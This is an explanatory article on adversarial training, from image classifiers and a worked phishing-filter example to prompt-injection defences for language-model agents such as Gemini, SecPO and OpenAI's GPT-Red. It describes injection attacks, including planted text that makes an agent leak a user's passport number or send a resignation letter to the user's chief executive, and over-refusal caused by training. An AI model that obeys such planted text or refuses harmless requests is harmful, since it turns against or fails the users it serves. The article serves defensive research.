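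Line 4 accounts for most of the computation. Each attack step needs its own gradient calculation, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as a normal one. Making the adversarial examples once, in advance, reduces the computation. One defence from 2018 did roughly this, using strong attacks on an earlier model and only one-step attacks on the model in training. It kept 15% accuracy when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, while the model of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% against changes twice as large.

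### Retraining the phishing filter

The phishing filter has weights w = (2, −1, 1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. It gave the phishing message (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4) a score of 0.4 and flagged it, but the attacked version x′ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5) scored −0.1 and got through. Suppose the developer now takes one training step of size η = 0.5 on x′, with the label "phishing". The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is

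$$\nabla_w L=-\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}\,x'=-0.525\,x'\qquad\text{for } s=-0.1$$

and for b it is −0.525. Subtracting half of each gives

$$w=(2.13,\,-0.92,\,1.58,\,-0.37),\qquad b=-0.74$$

The original message now scores 0.84. The absolute weights still add up to 5, so an attack with a limit of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.5, to 0.34, and the filter catches the attacked message.

However, a legitimate message with the features (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which used to score −0.20, now scores 0.23, so the filter wrongly flags it. An attack can still shift the filter's scores as much as before, and the filter now gives every message a higher score. This example shows one training step on one phishing message. Real training would also include legitimate messages, altered to raise their scores rather than lower them.

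If the developer had trained on both messages in one batch, the third and fourth weights would have shrunk slightly, to 1.47 and −0.48. This change is better because the two messages have the same values for urgent words and business text, so those features don't help to separate them but give the attacker two more things to alter. A filter with the weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and b = −0.2 would classify both messages correctly under any attack with a limit below 0.1. An attack can make the original filter misclassify the phishing message at a limit just over 0.08, and the legitimate one at just over 0.04.

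No filter can do better than that on this pair, even with more training or a larger model. An attacker with a limit of 0.1 can turn either message into (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4), and whatever the filter decides about that message will be wrong for one of the two originals.

### Results on image classifiers

Most research on adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The usual limit on an attack is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

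Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered that to 87.3%, and the network then reached 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Its accuracy was higher against attackers who knew less, at 64.2% when the attack came from a separately trained copy of the network and 86.0% when it came from a copy with ordinary training. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify, an ordinary network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method, while the adversarially trained one kept at least 89.3% under every attack the researchers tried.

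The CIFAR-10 figure has held up well. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports 44% robust accuracy for the same model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks, according to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it. The drop of less than two points under stronger attacks is small compared with the drops for many other defences from the same period.

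The table shows the leaders in July 2026, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The last column gives the accuracy of the best model without adversarial training.

| Images | Limit on changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
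| ImageNet (larger photographs) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The four leading models all use an addition called MeanSparse and date from 2024, the year of the newest models on the leaderboard. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) takes a model that has already had adversarial training, records the average value of each internal feature, and replaces any value close to that average with the average itself. The theory is that small variations around the average carry little information but can be exploited by an attacker. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. The underlying model is by Bartoldson and colleagues, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first.

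Bartoldson and colleagues trained the classifier on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images from a generative model, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the rule of thumb they use, training Llama 7B, a small general-purpose language model, took about 4 × 10²². The classifier therefore needed at least a fortieth as much computation to distinguish objects such as frogs and trucks, with about three-quarters of its answers correct under attack.

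More computing power will not close the gap either. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of data. Extrapolating from the results, they predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024.

The researchers then examined the 2,629 test images that their model misclassified under attack. Three of them and GPT-4 tried to classify these images, and 727 turned out to be invalid because the attack had obscured the original object or made it look like something else. Like the message halfway between phishing and legitimate mail, these images no longer fit their "correct" label. Assuming people would correctly classify every image that the model did, their average accuracy would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people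 are a very small sample, but the result suggests that part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with other robust models, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by adding the protection. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. On average, the robust models were less accurate than the best undefended model, by margins ranging from 7.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 limit to 29.5 on CIFAR-100.

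Adversarial training does not explain all of that gap, because the best undefended models often have better designs and more data. Compared with undefended models of the same design, robust models scored between 4.0 and 14.0 points lower on average. This estimate is fairer, though it covers fewer models and takes the undefended figures from several sources. When Bunzel also allowed comparisons with closely related designs, only two robust models in the collection did better than their undefended counterparts, by at most 0.4 points.

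The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. Larger models seem to help. Mądry and colleagues found that a robust boundary between classes is more complicated than an ordinary one, and that very small networks assigned every image to the same class under adversarial training. Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent or a result of imperfect training. The phishing example shows that some of it can be inherent when examples of different classes lie close together, but not how much of the accuracy gap on photographs this explains.

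Whether the added robustness justifies the lost accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks happen. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model gets about 640 of every 10,000 clean images wrong, compared with 50 for the best undefended model. Assuming the undefended model fails on every attacked image, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7% of all images are attacked. Most systems probably face far fewer attacks than that. But errors are rarely equally bad, and a face recognition system that lets one impostor into a bank account may do more harm than one that asks a hundred customers to try again.

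### Attacks outside the training set

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kind of attack it was trained on. Kurakin and colleagues showed this by training an ImageNet model on one-step attacks. At a perturbation limit of 8, the training raised accuracy under one-step attacks from 27.2% to 74.5%, but under a multi-step attack it raised accuracy only from 1.8% to 3.0%. It lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point.

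Part of the problem with one-step training is what Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the correct label to decide which way to push each input. In the phishing filter, it pushes every phishing message in one direction and every legitimate message in the opposite one. A flexible model can learn to infer the label from the push without becoming any harder to fool. Their model did better on attacked images than on clean ones, whereas an effective attack should make it do worse. The effect disappears if the attack takes several steps, because the changes are then less predictable, or if it doesn't use the correct label.

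Robustness also depends on the size of the changes used in training. Kurakin and colleagues found that a model trained with one fixed limit on the size of the change became robust only to changes of that size, so they drew a new limit at random for each image. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier did well against changes of every size up to its training limit, but failed abruptly a little above it.

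A model that resists attacks under one measure of perturbation size, called a norm, may also be weak under another. Athalye and colleagues warn that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited protection under other norms. The testing tool *Auto-ART* (2026) therefore attacks each model under three norms to expose failures that a single-norm leaderboard would miss.

Many real attacks do not fit any of these norms. The phishers whose pages Apruzzese and colleagues examined cropped logos and changed the style of company names, which alters some pixels by far more than 8/255. A detector that topped RobustBench might be no better than others against these changes. Its developer could use cropped and restyled logos in adversarial training instead, but would first have to think of those tricks, and the phishers could then think of others.

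### Gradient masking and broken defences

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to adversarial training that need less computation, but a large share failed because of gradient masking. This happens when a defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient to follow, but the adversarial examples still exist.

Suppose the owner of the phishing filter replaces the score with a verdict, 1 for phishing and 0 for legitimate. The boundary hasn't moved, so x′ still gets through. But a tiny change to a message almost never changes the verdict, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The fast gradient sign method now produces no change to the message, and the filter would appear perfectly robust in a test based on that method.

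Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Some contained steps with no usable derivative. Others added randomness, which made each gradient partly noise, or ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

In their main technique, backward pass differentiable approximation, the attacker runs the defended model unchanged but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the troublesome step. For the phishing filter, the attacker ignores the conversion to a verdict when computing the gradient, which recovers the weights w and the original attack. For randomised defences, the attacker can use expectation over transformation, as with stickers that have to work from many angles.

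Adversarial training was one of the two methods that did not rely on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues' attacks on Mądry and colleagues' model sometimes succeeded, but no more often than the original paper had predicted.

Something is wrong with a robustness test if a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss. An attacker with no limit on changes should also bring accuracy to zero, since they could replace every picture with plain grey. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on machine learning in vote counting, describes a network that kept 16% accuracy against one multi-step attack with no limit. The researchers concluded that the attack was failing and improved their attack method.

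After 2018 most researchers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests were not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the defences turned out to add no robustness. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

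The original tests had often failed because researchers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a loss that didn't correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect search could have failed to find an adversarial example. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences made adversarial training less effective when combined with it, probably because the developers had trained against an attack that the added defence had weakened.

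*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) cut one defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of that paper had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests simple ways of cleaning up the web-shop pages that an AI agent sees. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did.

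This history is a reason for some caution about MeanSparse. Its replacement step has a gradient of zero near the average, much like the filter that returns only a verdict. AutoAttack includes a black-box attack, which makes a misleading result less likely, but an attack designed specifically for MeanSparse might erase part of the 1.57 points it added on CIFAR-10. The other 73.71 points come from the adversarially trained model alone.

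AI agents may make defences easier to test. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that people could not automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Carlini and colleagues later built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of published defences for AI agents to break. In the final version of the paper, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of versions that teachers had simplified as exercises. The models tested included Claude Opus 4, which is now several generations old, so current agents can probably do better.

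### Certified defences

Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower the figure. A certified defence gives a lower limit, because it comes with a proof that no change within a stated size can alter the model's answer on a particular input.

Randomised smoothing is a widely used method of this kind. The developer adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every feature, and the classifier gives the winning answer with probability p > ½, no change with an ℓ2 size below

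$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 1.28 for p = 0.9. The proof works because a small shift of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and can therefore change the share of votes for each answer only so much.

With σ = 0.1, the original phishing filter flags about 93% of noisy copies of the phishing message. The formula gives R ≈ 0.146, which for a linear filter is exactly the distance to the boundary. The successful attack moved four features by 0.1 each, an ℓ2 distance of 0.2, so it lay outside the certified range.

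The proof makes no assumptions about the attacker's method, and it makes gradient masking irrelevant. But it guarantees only that the answer will not change, and the answer may still be wrong. The developer has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong. Each prediction also requires many runs of the model. Noise makes images harder to classify, and increasing σ to allow a larger R makes them harder still.

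The certified range can also be small when measured per pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an attack that changes all of them equally only if each changes by no more than about 2/255, a quarter of the usual ℓ∞ limit. Developers who want the highest score against known attacks therefore tend to choose adversarial training, while certification suits those who need a guarantee within a small range. RobustBench accepts certified models but ranks them by the same attacks as other models.

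### Other methods called "adversarial"

Several other training methods have a min-max objective and "adversarial" in their names. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what the maximising player controls. In adversarial training, that player controls a limited change δ to a finished input and represents a real attacker who may appear later.

Adversarial training still produces a classifier that resists attacks when the attacker is itself a trained network. In *LAS-AT*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a "strategy network" that chooses the PGD settings for each image, such as the number and size of the steps. Its training rewards settings that raise the target classifier's loss, but also settings that leave the classifier more robust and still accurate on clean images after an update. The method therefore uses adversarial attack learning as part of adversarial training.

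In a standard generative adversarial network, the generator G turns random numbers z into images, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real:

$$\min_G\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The maximising player here is the discriminator, which controls only its own judgements. It provides feedback on how the generator's images differ from real ones, and developers usually discard it after training. There is no attacker, and the formula contains no altered input x + δ or limit ε. The training produces a network that generates realistic pictures.

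Domain-adversarial training deals with data from different places. Suppose a developer has labelled phishing messages from a bank and wants a filter for a hospital, whose messages have no labels. A filter trained at the bank may rely on features that only bank mail has. The developer splits the model into a part that extracts features, with parameters θ_f, and a part that predicts the label, with parameters θ_y. A third part, with parameters θ_d, tries to tell from the features whether a message came from the bank or the hospital:

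$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\; L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

L_y is the loss on the phishing labels, L_d is the loss on guessing the source, and λ sets the balance between them. Training adjusts the third part to make L_d small and the feature extractor to make it large, so the extractor learns features that hide where a message came from. The method protects against unintended changes in circumstances. A filter trained this way might work better at the hospital, but nothing in its training would stop a phisher from getting past it with the same small changes as before.

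## Adversarial training of language models and agents

A developer who trains an image classifier on altered pictures knows the right answer for each one, but a developer who trains a language model on attacks has to decide what the right response is. When a user attempts a jailbreak, the right response may be a refusal or a safe completion, which offers as much help as possible while leaving out the harmful part. When an agent reads planted instructions, the right response is the one it would have given without them.

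Write u for the user's request, c for the material the model reads and p for the text an attacker adds to it. Adversarial training against prompt injection then looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,c)}\Big[\max_{p\in P}\,L\big(\theta,\,(u,\,c\oplus p),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

where y* is a good reply to the clean material and P is the set of texts the attacker could plant. For images, one number such as 8/255 defines the permitted changes. P has no such boundary, since a planted text can have any length, language or style. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, consider it intractable to list all possible attacks, so training can cover only a sample of them.

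Finding each attack in the sample also takes a lot of computation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that one standard gradient method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. Mądry and colleagues needed seven steps for a photograph. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, report that the fastest gradient methods for text take about one minute of GPU time per example. At that rate, attacking each of their 19,157 training examples once would take a single GPU 13 days, and the attacks would go out of date as the model's parameters changed.

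### Training on attacks prepared in advance

The solution that needs the least computation is to prepare the attacks once and fine-tune the model on them. Meta-SecAlign, the defended model that Yin and colleagues' trained attacker later beat, was fine-tuned this way on attacks made from simple templates. A program takes an ordinary training example, made up of an instruction and some data, and pastes an instruction from another example into the data. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the planted text asks for an anagram of "fire". The preferred reply is the program, and the rejected reply is the anagram, "rife".

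Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply y_w more likely relative to the rejected reply y_l:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x')}\right)$$

Here x′ is the input with the planted text, π_θ gives the probabilities of the model being trained, and π₀ gives those of the original, undefended model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant.

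Chen and colleagues argue that this loss limits the model's security because it measures progress from the undefended model, which is insecure on these inputs. Suppose β is 1 and the undefended model gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.8. If training has brought both to 0.4, the loss is only 0.12, although the model is as likely to obey the attacker as the user. The SecPO loss instead compares the model with the undefended model's behaviour on the clean input x. If the undefended model gives the two replies probabilities of 0.8 and 0.001 on x, the SecPO loss is 6.7. Its gradient points in the same direction as that of the first loss but is about nine times as large, so training keeps correcting the model.

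### Working on internal representations

Some developers avoid searching through texts by attacking the numbers inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents the text as lists of numbers, which can change by small amounts, as pixel values can. Shi and colleagues describe two such methods. In latent adversarial training, Casper and colleagues alter the numbers in the hidden layers and train the model to behave well despite the changes. Xhonneux and colleagues alter the numbers that represent the input tokens, and use a second loss on ordinary data to keep the model useful.

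These attacks take little compute because the developer can again use the gradient to find them. But the altered numbers may not correspond to any text an attacker could write, and a real attack may change them in ways that training never covered. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on such attacks could also make a model more robust to text attacks on its safeguards. Chen and colleagues tried a similar method against prompt injection and did not find it effective.

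Circuit Breakers, a defence by Zou and colleagues, also works on representations, but it disrupts them when the model starts to produce something harmful. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, write its two aims roughly as

$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \max\!\big(0,\cos(r_\ell,r^0_\ell)\big)\ \text{(harmful)},\qquad \min_\theta \sum_\ell \|r_\ell-r^0_\ell\|_2^2\ \text{(harmless)}$$

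where r and r⁰ are the representations at layer ℓ in the trained and original models. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the model's internal state away from its old direction on harmful replies and leaves it alone on harmless ones.

Simko and colleagues warn that a model could satisfy this objective by changing its representations without making the harmful reply any less likely, so they also penalise the likelihood of harmful text directly. Their main addition is to train the model to prefer "honeypots" when the defence fails. These are replies that automated judges often flag as harmful but that are useless in practice, such as advice to build malware by tapping the Ctrl key three times. The training penalises honeypots too, but less than usable instructions. In most settings, the training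 also lowered the average rate of successful jailbreaks.

### Google's training of Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind trained Gemini, a commercial model, on prepared attacks. In the tests that Shi and colleagues report, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation containing text planted by an attacker. The attacker wants Gemini to send out private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker has not seen that conversation, so the same planted text has to work across many different conversations.

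The researchers built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations with different tools and different kinds of private information.
2. They used automated searches to find planted texts that worked, and had a language model expand these into many thousands more.
3. They produced a correct response to each attack by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only responses in which the model ignored the attacker and did the user's task.

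They fine-tuned the model on these examples, without needing a warning, and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often the best planted text from each search method obtained a passport number.

| Tool | Search method | Gemini 2.0, undefended | Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
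| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points. The training worked best against beam search, which adds random tokens, and worst against TAP, which uses natural language. The trained model was also newer and more capable than the one it was compared with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so the training may have lowered the success rate by more than the table shows.

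Gemini 2.5 appeared much more robust in a test with fixed attacks than in the adaptive tests. The fixed test used 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, with tools that were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

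In the calendar scenario, a warning in the prompt protected the model better than adversarial training did. The warning cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. However, it tells the model not to reveal private information, which a user may sometimes want it to share. The researchers also suspect that the warning is too closely suited to their simple test and might fail against attacks that take several steps.

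### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested in October 2025 show how common this gap between fixed and adaptive tests is. The table gives the adaptive success rates for 11 of them. For the twelfth, Data Sentinel, they instead measured the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was over 80%, about the same as without the defence.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Adaptive attack success rate |
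|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Wording of the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training the model | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

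The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table does not rank them. It does show that training a model on weak attacks protected it no better than the other approaches did. Fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time.

Fixed tests are misleading because defenders often train on the kinds of attack the tests contain. For most machine-learning tasks, a model that has learned only familiar cases is still partly useful, but in security the attacker can look for unfamiliar ones. Nasr and colleagues also found that automated attacks can miss weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded on all of them.

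A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of a good defence. *RAISED* (2026) reports an attempt to test a newer trained defence with Yin and colleagues' attack method. In most configurations the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper omits the runs from its results and claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

### Searching for attacks during training

Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model researchers were repeating a mistake from work on images, where only optimising the attacks during training had produced meaningful robustness. In 2026 Chen and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop Meta-SecAlign, applied that approach to prompt injection. They used a language model to search for attacks, which avoids both slow gradient methods and the compute needed to train an attacker. The method works as follows for each batch of examples.

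1. An attacker model proposes eight versions of each planted instruction.
2. The current version of the model in training answers all of them.
3. A judge model scores how far each answer follows the planted instruction.
4. The program keeps the best version and gives the judge's comments to the attacker. After 30 rounds, it has tried 240 versions.
5. The developer updates the model's parameters on the strongest one, with the reply to the clean input as the preferred answer.

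Training a model with 8 billion parameters took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. The researchers then reused the attacks from that run to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B in seven hours on eight GPUs. The table compares this model with an undefended model and one trained with the Meta-SecAlign method. AgentDojo and DTaP are benchmarks of tasks for agents.

| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
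|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks that succeed | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attacks that succeed within 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, strong fixed attacks that succeed | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Meta-SecAlign removed almost all of the risk from weak fixed attacks but almost none from adaptive ones. SecPO did far better against both, including against search methods its developers had not used in training. But the adaptive test on AgentDojo covered only 80 cases, so the 8.8% attack success rate represents seven successful attacks, and a better attacker may find more.

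The larger model became much more robust even though its developers trained it on a fixed set of attacks they had optimised against another model. This result also qualifies the lesson from images, because the strength of the attacks may matter more than whether the developer computes new ones for each model.

A more ambitious method trains the attacker as well. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues first train an attacker alone, then update the attacker and defender in alternation. As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. But the attacker's range of attacks tended to shrink during training, which is a serious problem because the defender learns little from many versions of the same attack.

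### OpenAI's browser agent and GPT-Red

OpenAI has used trained attacker models on its products since at least late 2025. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to attack the Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on the user's behalf. The attacker can first test an attack in a simulator and see the agent's reasoning and actions, which outsiders cannot see in full.

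In one attack it found, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation instead. OpenAI trained the agent on attacks like this one, concentrating on those the agent had failed to resist, and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the training, so its account does not show how well the training worked.

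The following July, OpenAI published measurements for a stronger attacker called GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training it with about as much computation as the company used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training against a varied group of defenders fixed this, because an attack that beat one defender often failed against another.

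OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack imitates the model's private reasoning, exploiting a weakness that Ye and colleagues had also found. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had also been trained for robustness, but not against a strong automated attacker.

Other results for GPT-5.6 vary widely with the test:

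- According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the main version of the model, Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.
- TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports from an August update to the system card that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two other versions.
- Wallace and colleagues also tested the model on strong attacks, data sets and a whole field of work, agentic coding, that they had kept out of its training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks.

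The last result is the best evidence about unfamiliar attacks, though grading errors may account for some of the failures. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from a 2025 competition, but those attacks were a fixed set aimed at older models. GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, so GPT-5.6's robustness in those areas is less certain.

System cards from other companies are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but this score does not show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training.

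### Raising the attacker's cost

Developers do not claim that training will end these attacks. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which are unlikely ever to disappear, and aims to make prompt injection steadily more difficult and expensive. Shi and colleagues likewise treat adversarial training as one layer of defence among several. Nasr and colleagues accept that even weak filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, but do not consider a defence secure if an attacker can break it with a day on a GPU cluster.

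Later results partly support the cost argument. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker was limited to 150 queries, but 66% when the attacker could use the full budget. Limiting queries therefore helps, and a provider can add to the protection from training by quickly closing suspicious accounts.

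Google's figures for Gemini 2.5 are less encouraging. Five of the six searches still found a planted text that worked at least sometimes, and four of those five took no more queries than they had against Gemini 2.0. The texts found against Gemini 2.5 were less effective, so the query counts are not strictly comparable. Against Gemini 2.0, finding a highly successful text had cost less than $10.

An attacker's search cost per target also falls as the number of targets grows. If a planted text costs $1,000 to find but works on many people's assistants, sending it to a million of them brings the search cost down to a tenth of a cent each. This is why Shi and colleagues concentrate on texts that work across many conversations. Frequent retraining can help by shortening the time such a text stays useful. Simko and colleagues' honeypots can also help, because someone who automates jailbreaks then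 has to pay for a better judge, or a person, to find the useful replies.

### The cost of over-refusal

Adversarial training can make a model less useful by teaching it to refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks. In the extreme case, a model that refuses everything is perfectly robust but useless. An adversarially trained agent may also ignore information it was supposed to use, such as a changed meeting time in an email. The retrained phishing filter had the same fault when it began to flag legitimate mail.

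As with image classifiers, adversarial training can do more harm than good when attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 contains an attack, and that training cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 5%. Over a million requests, this prevents 45 successful attacks. If training also makes the model refuse another 1% of harmless requests, that adds about 10,000 mistaken refusals. This may still be worthwhile for an agent that can make bank transfers, but probably not for one that recommends films.

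Developers limit over-refusal by including ordinary tasks in the training and penalising the model for changing its behaviour on them. Simko and colleagues add a term to the training objective that keeps the trained model's outputs close to those of the original. Similarly, agents defending against GPT-Red lost part of their reward if they resisted an attack by abandoning the user's task.

Shi and colleagues argue that adversarial training need not make a model worse, though earlier studies often found a small loss of quality. Their main public evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a leaderboard of users' preferences. This rules out a large loss, but a small one would be hard to detect without an otherwise identical model that was not adversarially trained.

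Chen and colleagues made that comparison on a benchmark in which the agent has to act on information it finds. Their model completed 71.7% of tasks, the same as the undefended model. OpenAI also reports no loss of general ability from its training with GPT-Red, and tested specifically for over-refusal. In its safety overview of the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. A new model can therefore improve on both counts, although a developer may still have to trade one against the other within a single training run.

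### Which practices count as adversarial training

Companies often describe several kinds of safety work together, so it can be hard to tell which of them changed the model. The table separates them by whether the developer updates the model's parameters using attacks.

| Practice | What happens | Does the developer update the model on attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The developer trains the model on attacks, with good responses as the target | Yes |
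| Red teaming | People or programs look for weaknesses with the owner's consent | Only if the results go into training |
| Adversarial testing | The tester measures how often attacks succeed | No |
| Ordinary refusal training | The model learns to refuse openly harmful requests | No, because the requests are not disguised |
| Input and output filters | A separate program blocks suspicious text | No, though the developer may train the filter on attacks |

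Some defences are hard to place in the table. RPO optimises a prompt against known attacks, which resembles adversarial training, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Data Sentinel adversarially trains a detector with a min-max objective, but the model that the detector protects remains as vulnerable as before.

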